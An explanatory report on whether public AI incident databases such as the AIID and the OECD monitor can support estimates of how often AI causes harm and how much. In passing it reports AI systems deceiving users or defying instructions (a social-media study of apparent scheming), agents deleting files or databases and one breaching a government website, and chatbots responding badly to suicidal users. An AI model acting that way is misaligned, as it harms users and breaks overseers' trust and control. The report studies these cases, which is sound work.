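# Can AI incident data support quantitative estimates of harm?

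## What an estimate of harm consists of, and which records exist

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known public collections, gives as examples a driverless car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that sets off a market "flash crash", and a facial recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that has tried to standardise the term "AI incident", still described it as "emerging", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

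Public databases now hold records of thousands of AI incidents, and insurers have begun to survey businesses about the AI risks they face. Policymakers, insurers and businesses want to use this data to estimate how often AI causes harm and how much harm it does. Whether the data can support such estimates depends on what an estimate of harm consists of.

### Exposure, frequency, severity and expected loss

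Any estimate of harm starts from exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. Exposure might be miles driven for driverless cars, conversations for chatbots, or firm-years (the number of firms using a product multiplied by the years of use) for business software. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that for most kinds of AI harm, exposure data either do not exist or are not public.

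Frequency is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Severity is the size of the harm from one event, in money or on some other stated scale, such as injuries or deaths. Insurers work with the same division. An actuary, the specialist who prices insurance, wants to know how probable losses are and how their financial consequences are distributed, as Weber, Scherer and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Insurance*, explain in a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency. Multiplying the parts together gives the expected loss:

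expected loss = exposure × frequency × mean severity

Take an invented case. A thousand firms use some AI tool for a year, which makes 1,000 firm-years of exposure. Each year 2% of them have an incident, so about 20 firms do, and the mean loss is $50,000. Then

1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000,000 a year,

or $1,000 per firm. An insurer that covered all of them would have to collect about that much in premiums just to pay the claims, before any costs or profit.

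Suppose 1,000 firms use an AI tool in one year and 20 of them have an incident, a frequency of 2%. Even a complete list of incidents supplies only the 20. Without the number of firms using the tool, nobody can tell a dangerous tool with few users from a fairly safe one with many. If 3,000 firms use the tool the next year and 30 of them have an incident, the yearly count rises by half while the frequency falls to 1%.

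The inputs also have to describe the same events. If the 2% comes from a survey in which firms counted every embarrassing chatbot answer, and the $50,000 comes from disputes that ended in court, the product will be far too high. Mengesha and colleagues guard against this by putting the question into a set form before counting anything: how many of this particular event happen per period among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm?

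### Four questions that need different data

People who ask for "the numbers" on AI harm may want any of four things, and each needs better data than the one before.

The easiest question to answer is whether a given kind of harm has occurred at all, because one well-documented case is enough. For example, a single court sanction against a lawyer for filing citations that a language model made up shows that the risk is real, however many other cases went unrecorded. The AI Incident Database exists largely to document that such harms occur, because its founders wanted developers to learn from past failures and avoid repeating them.

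It is much harder to tell whether the harm is growing. That requires records from two periods, collected the same way, and some idea of how exposure changed between them. The records need not be complete. If a database picks up one event in fifty in both years, a doubling of records still reflects a doubling of events. But if that fraction changes, the change in records no longer matches the change in events. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and one of its editors, Daniel Atherton, attributes part of the rise to closer media attention (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). NASA's voluntary reporting system for flight safety has the same limitation, and NASA warns users that the reports cannot yield a total frequency or a stable trend (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026).

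The number of recorded incidents can rise while the rate of harm falls, as an estimate by Mengesha and colleagues shows. They asked in how many conversations about suicide or self-harm with US users a chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise that, taken alone, would suggest chatbots' responses were getting worse. They then used usage data and figures OpenAI had published about its own models to estimate the totals. The estimated number of bad conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from roughly 60% to 33%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the researchers' own model gave only a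 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

To estimate the average yearly loss, an analyst needs absolute numbers, so the factor of fifty that cancelled out of the trend carries through in full to the estimate. The analyst also needs the size of each loss, which some database records include. The entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 include voice-cloning and deepfake frauds that cost their victims from about $2,000 to nearly $1 million. Entries in the same batch on election deepfakes or invented quotations describe harms with no obvious dollar value.

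The hardest question is how bad a rare year could be, and even a correct average does little to answer it. The thousand hypothetical firms might lose $1 million every year, or nothing for forty-nine years and $50 million in the fiftieth, when a supplier they all depend on fails. The expected loss is the same in both cases. Estimating how bad a rare year could be requires knowledge of the largest losses, since a few of them can make up much of the total, and of how losses cluster. The public has used general-purpose chatbots in large numbers only since late 2022, so even a complete record of incidents would probably not include a one-in-fifty-year event.

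### The public incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports of "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment", according to its guide for editors. Members of the public submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what becomes a record. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The database credits Atherton, its lead editor, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the collection. Its incident numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. That number depends on the editors' work as well as on events in the world. For example, a run of entries from Kosovo appeared that summer because Atherton had decided to go back through the local press there. In *AI Incident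 Roundup*, Atherton (2026) gives this explanation and warns against reading such clusters as frequencies.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its records from the AIID, currently 1,600 of them, and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. Its makers have spot-checked the sorting but have not yet completed a systematic validation. The tracker makes the AIID easier to search, but agreement between the two doesn't confirm either one, because they draw on the same reports.

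Charlie Pownall started AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as independent of government and industry. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and AIAAIC reviews each one before adding it. Its scope is wider than the AIID's because it accepts controversies over secretive systems as well as incidents. The best recent guide to its size is the dataset in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which included 1,478 AIAAIC entries.

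By far the largest collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which an OECD expert group develops with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. AIM uses automated tools instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and passes on those about AI, and language models then pick out the relevant events. AIM also collects hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not.

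At the start of December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. This total is easy to misuse as a count of harms because it includes hazards, which have not yet caused any. When Mengesha and colleagues looked in the spring, AIM listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so hazards made up more than a third of the entries. The hazards dated 1 December include a credit-rating agency's stress test and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. The OECD reasonably calls AIM a "media discourse monitor".

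Adding these totals together would count some events more than once, because the same event often appears in several databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM as they stood in early September 2026, screened out AIM reports in which AI had done no harm, and merged the duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM alone. This is probably the best available count of the AI incidents recorded in these three databases, but without a denominator it can't give an incident rate.

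### Court files, regulators' files, insurance claims and surveys

The remaining sources have an advantage over news reports because their information comes from someone involved in the event or responsible for investigating it, but most of these sources are closed to outsiders.

A case enters court records when a person sues, a prosecutor brings charges or a judge notices something wrong in a filing. The evidence can be detailed, and a judgment or settlement may give the harm a monetary value. But courts do not sort cases by whether AI was involved, so their records provide no total of AI cases to compare with the databases' totals. Some cases reach the databases indirectly. The AIID's summer 2026 batch, for example, includes several sanctions against lawyers over invented citations. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM.

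Regulators receive reports from the companies they supervise. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that the Act doesn't require anyone to combine or publish these reports, and that its definition of "serious" leaves out many harms most people would call serious. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to a handful of developers and cover catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. Neither law requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI, so reports to regulators don't provide a public total either. Rules written for a particular industry can produce more usable data, and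 the same researchers count vehicle crash filings among the few sources from which an analyst can read a figure directly.

Insurance claims should be the best evidence on severity, because insurers check losses before paying for them. However, a claims file covers only what the policy covers, and Weber and colleagues note that this may exclude damage to a firm's reputation. AI claims would also be hard to find. Policies written specifically for AI are only starting to appear, and insurers are mostly adapting existing cyber and liability cover, according to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. A loss caused by a faulty AI output may therefore be recorded as a cyber claim and not identified as an AI loss.

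Business surveys differ from other records because firms answer them whether or not an incident reached the press or a court. Consultancies, insurers and trade bodies commission them, and the respondents are usually managers. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people with a say in corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. These answers show demand and worry, but estimating a yearly loss would require asking firms what happened and what it cost.

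### Cyber insurance as a precedent

Insurers have already faced much of this with cyber risk, which also arrived with a new technology and without a long shared history of losses. In 2024, Weber and colleagues still named the lack of public data as a major obstacle. They list other difficulties that apply to AI almost unchanged: the process that generates losses shifts as technology and attackers change, very large losses are more common than standard models predict, and firms that rely on connected systems can suffer losses at the same time.

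AI records show the same instability. Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems in the AIID's reports. Booth reports that incidents linked to deepfake video have since outnumbered those three combined. A frequency estimated in 2022 would have been a poor guide to 2025. As with cyber risk, businesses also share suppliers. Many build on the same few models, and Jia and colleagues suggest that a failure in one could resemble a failure of critical infrastructure. They also expect insurers to be wary of offering high coverage limits, as insurers were in the early days of cyber cover.

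Estimates of damage from cyber incidents are a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants a single global figure. Weber and colleagues cite one series that put the yearly worldwide damage at $445 billion in 2014, $600 billion in 2018 and $1 trillion in 2020. Other estimates, which used different definitions and methods, reached six times as much.

The comparison between cyber and AI losses has limits because a cyber event is a departure from normal operation, such as a data leak or a system outage, whereas AI can do harm while working as its designers intended. The AIID has separate records of allegations that pricing software helped California petrol stations coordinate higher prices and that a hiring tool secretly scored job applicants. Neither involves a breakdown or an intruder. A deepfake scam does involve a criminal, but the video generator works properly and the victim may never have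 used it. People often say that cyber losses need an attacker and AI losses do not, but this distinction is less useful. Weber and colleagues include technical malfunction and human error among the causes of cyber risk, and plenty of AI harm, especially fraud, involves a criminal.

This makes harm harder to estimate. Frequency is harder to observe because a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision, whereas a firm usually finds out eventually that its systems are down. A count of firms is a poor measure of exposure because the loss often falls on people outside the firm that runs the system. Severity can depend on unsettled law. Jia and colleagues describe the application of product liability rules to AI software as complex and uncertain, so the cost to a company of a biased or infringing output may depend on rulings that no court has yet made. Methods from cyber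 insurance should transfer fairly well to AI losses that take the form of outages, breaches or theft, but they offer much less for discrimination or for prices that are slightly too high for everyone.

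## Turning reports into a count of incidents

Estimating how often incidents occur requires a count of events, but the public databases start from news articles. One event can produce dozens of articles, and one article can describe thousands of events, so someone has to decide which articles belong together and what each record represents. Volunteers and editors make these decisions at the AI Incident Database (AIID), while language models make them at the OECD's monitor (AIM), and the two methods produce different errors.

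### From article to record

In the AIID, a report is a source document, usually a news article, and an incident ID is a short account of an event written by the editors. They can attach any number of reports to each incident ID.

Mengesha and colleagues describe correspondence between the AIID and its contributors, which indicates that most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some also set up keyword alerts or search systematically. The web form asks for the article's address, author, date and full text. An editor then searches the existing records for the same people, places, systems and court cases. If the event is already recorded, the editor adds the article as another report on it. If the event is new, the editor creates an incident ID, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in the date, the developer, the deployer and who was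 harmed.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five conditions for a new incident: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. A later lawsuit, recall or regulator's notice about the same event normally goes on the existing record. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 4,743 reports attached to 962 incidents in March 2025, with 1 to 58 reports each. Counting reports instead of incidents would have given a total almost five times as high.

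*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) points out that editors do this matching by hand, which leaves room for inconsistent judgements. It gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, while another reported that 24 were sent to hospital. An editor has to recognise these as the same accident, and anyone who later adds up injuries has to choose between the two numbers.

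The OECD's published method for AIM uses no human readers at any step. The commercial service Event Registry groups articles about the same event into clusters and passes on the clusters tagged with AI concepts such as "facial recognition". A small language model discards those that look irrelevant. A larger one reads a summary of each remaining cluster and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles in the same way, and the cluster takes their most common label. If two out of three articles about a crash treat it as a warning about future crashes, the crash could therefore be labelled a hazard.

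Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. Finally, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new cluster belongs with any of them.

AIM collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, and much of the reporting on serious harm comes later, when someone sues or an investigator publishes findings. An AIM entry dated 10 November 2026 describes Australia's plan for an AI regulator, which followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a health department website in June. The model classified the entry as an incident because the breach had already caused harm. Under the AIID's rules, the announcement would be a response attached to the record of the June breach. If AIM already had an entry for the breach, it has counted the breach twice.

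The OECD also changed its method in November 2024. It had sorted events with older machine-learning techniques, and it is still relabelling the earlier entries. Until it finishes, any chart that spans that date will partly reflect the change in classifier.

### Two definitions and two totals

The OECD defines an incident more broadly than the AIID in some respects. Its definition covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI leads to harm "directly or indirectly", and the harms include disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of labour and intellectual property law. But it requires actual harm, so a near miss, which the AIID counts as an incident, would be at most a hazard.

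Of the twenty newest entries on the OECD's site on 10 November 2026, thirteen were incidents and seven were hazards. In one incident, a man used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. In another, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he got back. The incidents also included a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs and a survey of American workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and then asked them to return. The hazards included a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years, Norwegian restrictions on new data centres, and a police warning in Hyderabad. According to the summary of the Hyderabad entry, AI-assisted attacks had caused significant fraud, but according to its explanation, no harm had yet occurred.

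It makes sense for a monitor of public debate to collect all of this, but the forged takeover bid and the survey each count as one incident, even though the survey covers many people and no particular event. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file aggregate studies like this as "issues", which the AIID keeps separate from incidents.

When Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in AIM in spring 2026, the AIID held 1,460 incidents. By mid-November, the newest record on the AIID's home page was number 1,828, and AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, the newest dated 10 November. The AIID's true count is probably a little lower than 1,828 because editors retire a number when they merge two records.

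AIM's total can fall. In September 2026, the OECD site showed about 17,629 entries when the newest was dated 14 September, but a copy of the page with an entry from 16 September showed about 17,048. The cause is unclear, though the relabelling of old entries might explain it. Anyone who quotes the total should give the date they looked it up.

The choice of database can change an incident count many times over. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. A researcher who used only the AIID would have counted about one twenty-eighth as many incidents.

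### Cleaning a search: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases before they made their estimate of chatbot conversations that encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it.

The researchers filtered AIM for US entries that involved chatbots or generated content and had led to death, injury or psychological harm. AIM has no bulk download, so they downloaded the results in batches of up to 100 and combined them. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many of these were repeat coverage of the same deaths and lawsuits. Others were composite narratives, meaning articles about chatbots' general tendency to respond badly. After removing the composites and merging the duplicates, the researchers had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

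A program used a language model to read each AIID record, decide whether it fit the question, and estimate how many instances of the harm it covered. The program found two matching records for 2024, both of suicides. It found twelve for 2025 and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

The researchers then read the twelve records. Six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were reports of safety tests in which testers got a chatbot to give a harmful response. The other three were composites, and two of these accounted for nearly all the estimated harm. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms, including suicide.

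| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM matches | 8 | 77 |
| AIM individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| AIID matches | 2 | 12 |
| AIID individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| AIID estimated number of harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

Depending on the row used, the problem tripled in a year or grew more than five-thousandfold. The cleaned counts from both databases tripled, but this agreement is only slightly reassuring, because the databases draw on largely the same press coverage and one more AIM case in 2024 would have reduced the AIM increase to a factor of 1.5.

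Which reports belong in a clean dataset depends on the question. A count of deaths must exclude the composites and the safety tests. But Mengesha and colleagues had asked about conversations, and one person's death may follow months of them. Six individual cases provide very little information about the number of bad conversations, so they turned to usage data for their estimate.

The OpenAI composite also shows how an automated count can confuse exposure with harm. The program counted people who showed signs of suicidal thinking while using a chatbot as though they had already been harmed. These people were exposed, in that a bad response could harm them. To estimate the number of harms, an analyst has to multiply the number of people exposed by the share who received a bad response.

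Few published counts include this much detail about the cleaning. But the paper is inconsistent about whether a language model or a person matched the AIM entries, so another team would struggle to repeat the matching exactly.

### Choices an analyst has to make and write down

Two careful people can count incidents in the same data and get different totals. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 records and describes the cases the editors found hardest. In many of them, it was unclear what should count as one incident.

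In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID has one record for the scandal, but counting each family as a separate incident would be just as defensible. A record from November 2026 also counts as one incident, though it covers a romance scam ring in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about $28 million). Other records have no countable victims. For example, the AIID includes a finding that YouTube's recommendations showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result, and Paeth and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered direct harm.

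Clusters of related events also complicate the count. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to open a record for every post, image or payment in a campaign, but they do allow one record for the whole campaign and another for a well-documented event within it. The same article can support both. This makes the database easier to search, but an analyst who adds up the records will count that event twice unless they check which records the editors have linked. The same problem arises with Tesla crashes. The AIID has entries for individual crashes and another for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal ones.

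The choice of date can move an event by years. AIID editors use the date of the event if they can establish it, otherwise the date when harm first occurred, and as a last resort the date of a court filing or news report. The Taiwanese ring began work in 2022, prosecutors charged its members in September 2026, and the AIID added it that November. It would count toward 2022 in a chart by start date but toward 2026 in a chart of new records.

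Counts of new records measure the editors' output rather than how many incidents happened in a given period, because each batch mixes recent events with old ones, as Atherton noted in the spring 2026 roundup. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 new incident IDs, and the one for May to July 2026 covers 148, so the editors' output rose by almost half in nine months. Sorting by event date fixes this problem, but counts for the most recent months will be too low until late reports arrive.

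Some events have no clear date. In the Dutch case, Paeth and colleagues could not tell when the faulty algorithm came into use, or when the harm to families whose children had gone into foster care could be said to have ended.

An analyst must also decide whether to count harms that are only alleged. The AIID's editors do not rule on whether a claim is true, and Richards and colleagues report that contributors could submit a harm if they could make a "plausible argument" that it had occurred. An analyst who wants only established harm could keep the records in which a court or regulator made a finding or the company admitted the event. Settlements would not qualify, because companies often settle without admitting anything. This filter would probably discard most of the database and overrepresent countries with active regulators. Totals for past years can also fall, since editors may remove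 a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved.

Near misses need their own rule. The AIID counts an event as a near miss only if harm was close and something outside the system prevented it. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this definition, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. AIM's hazards are a much looser category, as the German jobs forecast shows, so near misses and hazards should not share a column in a table.

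Judgements about harm that might have happened are also harder to reproduce. Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team independently coded a sample of 150 incidents. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.73 on the type of harm but only 0.58 on whether to mark a case as a plausible worst case when the reports could not confirm the harm. The two figures come from slightly different statistics. For the one used for type of harm, the usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.8, so even that score falls short.

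Counting incidents also requires deciding what makes something an AI event. AIID editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This test is sensible, but Paeth and colleagues admit that the answer is sometimes unobtainable, since nobody can rerun the event without the system. The test also excludes some events that AIM includes. For example, AIM lists a data breach that exposed more than 100 Korean corporate accounts for Anthropic's Claude through a flaw in another company's software. Atherton and McGregor put data leaks with a conventional cause outside the AIID's scope, even when the data belonged to an AI programme.

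They also exclude ordinary service outages, however many users complain, unless there is evidence of a serious consequence such as a material financial loss. This rule suits an archive of harm better than it suits an insurer that covers lost income. An outage at a widely used AI provider could cause many small business losses that no newspaper reports, and the insurer would want to count them.

### A checklist for published counts

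People regularly claim that AI incidents are rising, often citing AIM as evidence. On its page for the monitor in November 2026, the OECD said more cautiously that "AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention lately". The table below applies seven questions to the claim that incidents are rising, and the same questions can be used for any other count.

| Question | Answer for AIM |
|---|---|
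| What does one unit stand for? | A cluster of news articles, which may be about a crime, a survey or a forecast |
| Does the total include events without harm? | Yes. Hazards made up 37% of entries in spring 2026, although users can filter them out |
| How do the compilers remove duplicates? | Software compares summaries, but coverage after four days can create a new entry |
| Which date places an event in a period? | Often that of the news coverage, as with the June breach listed in November |
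| Did the method change during the period? | Yes, in November 2024, and the relabelling of older entries is unfinished |
| Has anyone checked a sample by hand? | Mengesha and colleagues did for one topic, and 77 matches became 3 cases |
| What is the count divided by? | All AI news events, which is not a measure of how much people use AI |

The last question matters most here because the OECD also reports on its page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. In a conference talk, the OECD team gave a slightly different result, with the number of incidents rising and their share of AI events roughly stable. Both results are consistent with the press now running more stories about AI harm and risk, and more about AI in general. Neither shows that harm has become more common. A falling share also doesn't show that AI has become safer, since a boom in stories about data centres would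 have the same effect.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) avoids the problem of a single total by sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage. Some shares grew, some shrank, and some rose and fell. These results also need careful interpretation, because shares must add up to 100%. For example, synthetic media's share could grow in a year when the number of deepfake stories did not change, because reporters wrote less about privacy.

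## From counts to rates: unreported incidents and missing exposure

Even a perfectly cleaned count covers only the incidents that reached the database, and it gives no hint of how much people used the systems involved. Three quantities determine its size:

recorded count = exposure × frequency × reporting probability

The reporting probability is the chance that an incident ends up in the data. A count can therefore rise because people use AI more, because AI use causes harm more often, or because journalists and editors catch a larger share of the harm.

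Suppose people use an AI tool a million times in one year, one use in 1,000 causes harm, and 2% of the harmful events reach a database. The next year they use it two million times, the rate of harm falls to 0.75 per 1,000 uses, and wider press interest raises the share reported to 4%.

Year one: 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 20 records

Year two: 2,000,000 × 0.00075 × 0.04 = 60 records

The count has tripled, although each use has become a quarter less likely to cause harm. An analyst has to divide the count by both exposure and reporting probability to estimate the frequency of harm per use. If the reporting probability could be anywhere between 1% and 10%, the frequency is uncertain by a factor of ten, and cleaning the records doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

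Real data raise the same difficulty. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chats in which AI systems seemed to deceive users or defy their instructions. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with the monthly number rising 4.9-fold. Posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But the number of posts doesn't measure how much people used AI agents, and several new agents came out in those months. The researchers say that more capable models, wider adoption, and changes in reporting habits and model behaviour could each plausibly have contributed.

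### Six filters between an event and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the reporting probability as the result of six filters, all of which an event must pass to enter a public database. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Filter | What has to happen | A harm that may drop out here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | A borrower gets an unfairly low credit score and never learns of it |
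| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | A fraud victim never finds out that the caller's voice was synthetic |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | A user deletes the chat that contained dangerous advice |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A firm restores a database that its AI agent deleted and tells nobody |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper covers a case in a language that no contributor reads |
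| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | An AI provider's outage causes many small losses that nobody documents |

Incentives matter most at the disclosure filter. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, calls for changes to liability and court discovery rules so that firms have reason to learn from incident data instead of hiding or destroying it. Governments also withhold information. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of terrorism cases kept secret for national security.

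The chances of passing each filter multiply, so modest differences at each one produce a large difference in what gets recorded. Suppose a fatal crash has a 95% chance of passing each of the six filters, while an unfair credit decision has a 50% chance. Out of 100 events of each kind, about 74 crashes would reach the database but only one or two credit decisions, and a reader might conclude that AI rarely treats borrowers unfairly.

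Mengesha and colleagues expect coverage to be best for sudden, dramatic and novel harms to vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking victims, such as a shocking answer from a US chatbot that goes viral, and worst for slow, diffuse harms to people with little power. One of their examples of the latter is a credit model outside the English-speaking world that penalises certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably holds only a subset of the world's AI incidents and hazards.

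No single reporting probability applies to a whole database. An analyst who finds that 10% of suicides linked to chatbots reach the press can't use that figure to estimate the total number of biased hiring cases from the recorded ones.

### A method that begins with the question

Mengesha and colleagues try to draw conclusions from public data despite these gaps. Their method starts with a set question, called SORT after its four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. The analyst therefore has to define the exposure before looking at any incidents.

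The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. The researchers rank that evidence in four tiers:

- **Tier 1:** an authoritative source gives the figure directly, as crash filings or a platform's transparency report might.
- **Tier 2:** the analyst combines partial sources, such as a survey and a census.
- **Tier 3:** experts give a plausible range because public figures can't support even a rough estimate.
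- **Tier 4:** the analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

When a range is wider than two orders of magnitude (say, 100 events to 10,000), the researchers treat "we can't tell" as a finding in its own right. That seems right, since the midpoint of such a range would look far more informative than it is. We can be only as confident in the whole result as we are in its weakest input, so good data on harm can't make up for a guess about exposure.

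For Tier 2 estimates, incident databases provide only a lower bound, because true harm can't be smaller than the harm already on record. The estimate usually has to come from other sources.

Finally, the analyst compares the two periods and places the result in one of four categories. Harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per unit is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. Results too uncertain to place are "unclassifiable". The categories describe only the direction of these changes, so total harm can be very large and still growing when it is classed as "mitigating".

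### How the chatbot estimate works

The estimate of the number of chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm shows how much estimates of this kind depend on their inputs. There is no public count of these conversations, so the researchers estimated the number in steps.

The researchers began with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's share of web traffic to AI services to scale this up to all chatbots, then counted 18% of the total as American, which gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to every chatbot and every week, and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024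 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate how many conversations went badly, they used OpenAI's published figures on how often its models gave undesired responses. They estimated the share of undesired responses at 60% from January 2024 to July 2025, 20% in August and September 2025, and 8% for the rest of that year. This gave an estimate of about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

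| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The change in the rate is 1.7 divided by 3, or about 0.56. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, although its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

The 60% for 2024 is an assumed input, and the 33% for 2025 is an average of OpenAI's three published shares, weighted by conversations in each part of the year. The rate falls because those shares fall. Incident records had almost no influence on the rate, since even the highest count from the AIID, about 110,000 for 2025, was far below 4 million.

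OpenAI's percentages also describe conversations about suicide and self-harm that it called "challenging". If chatbots respond better in more ordinary conversations on the subject, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high. The 0.15% comes from an October 2025 publication, so applying it to 2024 assumes that people were just as likely to bring up suicide with a chatbot that year.

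Other companies' chatbots are another source of error. Suppose ChatGPT handled 65% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot stayed at 60% bad responses all year. The overall rate would then have been about 43% instead of 33%, with about 5 million bad conversations. The rate would still have fallen, but by much less. Companion apps, which often play a character and tend to agree with the user, are popular with teenagers and could have a different rate.

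The researchers tried to allow for such errors with a simulation. They assumed that the harm figures were correct to within a factor of two and the exposure figures to within a factor of 1.5, both rough judgements. The simulation drew random values from these ranges and classified 58.6% of the draws as mitigating, 31.6% as unclassifiable and 9.8% as escalating.

The 58.6% is lower than the share of draws in which the rate fell. Applying the published formulas to the same inputs gives a falling rate and rising exposure in roughly 82% of draws, and a rising rate in about 14%. The method subtracts the smaller figure from the larger, treats the difference of 68 or 69 points as the most it can classify, and moves the rest to "unclassifiable". This is a deliberately cautious way to report a trend whose direction is in doubt. But all these percentages depend on the chosen factors, and none allows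 for the possibility that OpenAI's shares don't describe typical conversations.

### Three questions without an answer

In their appendix, the researchers applied the method to three other harms but could not classify any of them, because in each case they lacked exposure data, usable harm data or both.

One question was how many large financial firms suffered data breaches as a result of AI-enabled attacks. In Verizon's yearly reports on data breaches, breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon didn't know the size of the organisation for most of these breaches, so the number at large organisations may not have fallen. No source sorted the breaches by whether the attacker had used AI. Nobody knew the number of attempted attacks either, because failed ones mostly go unreported.

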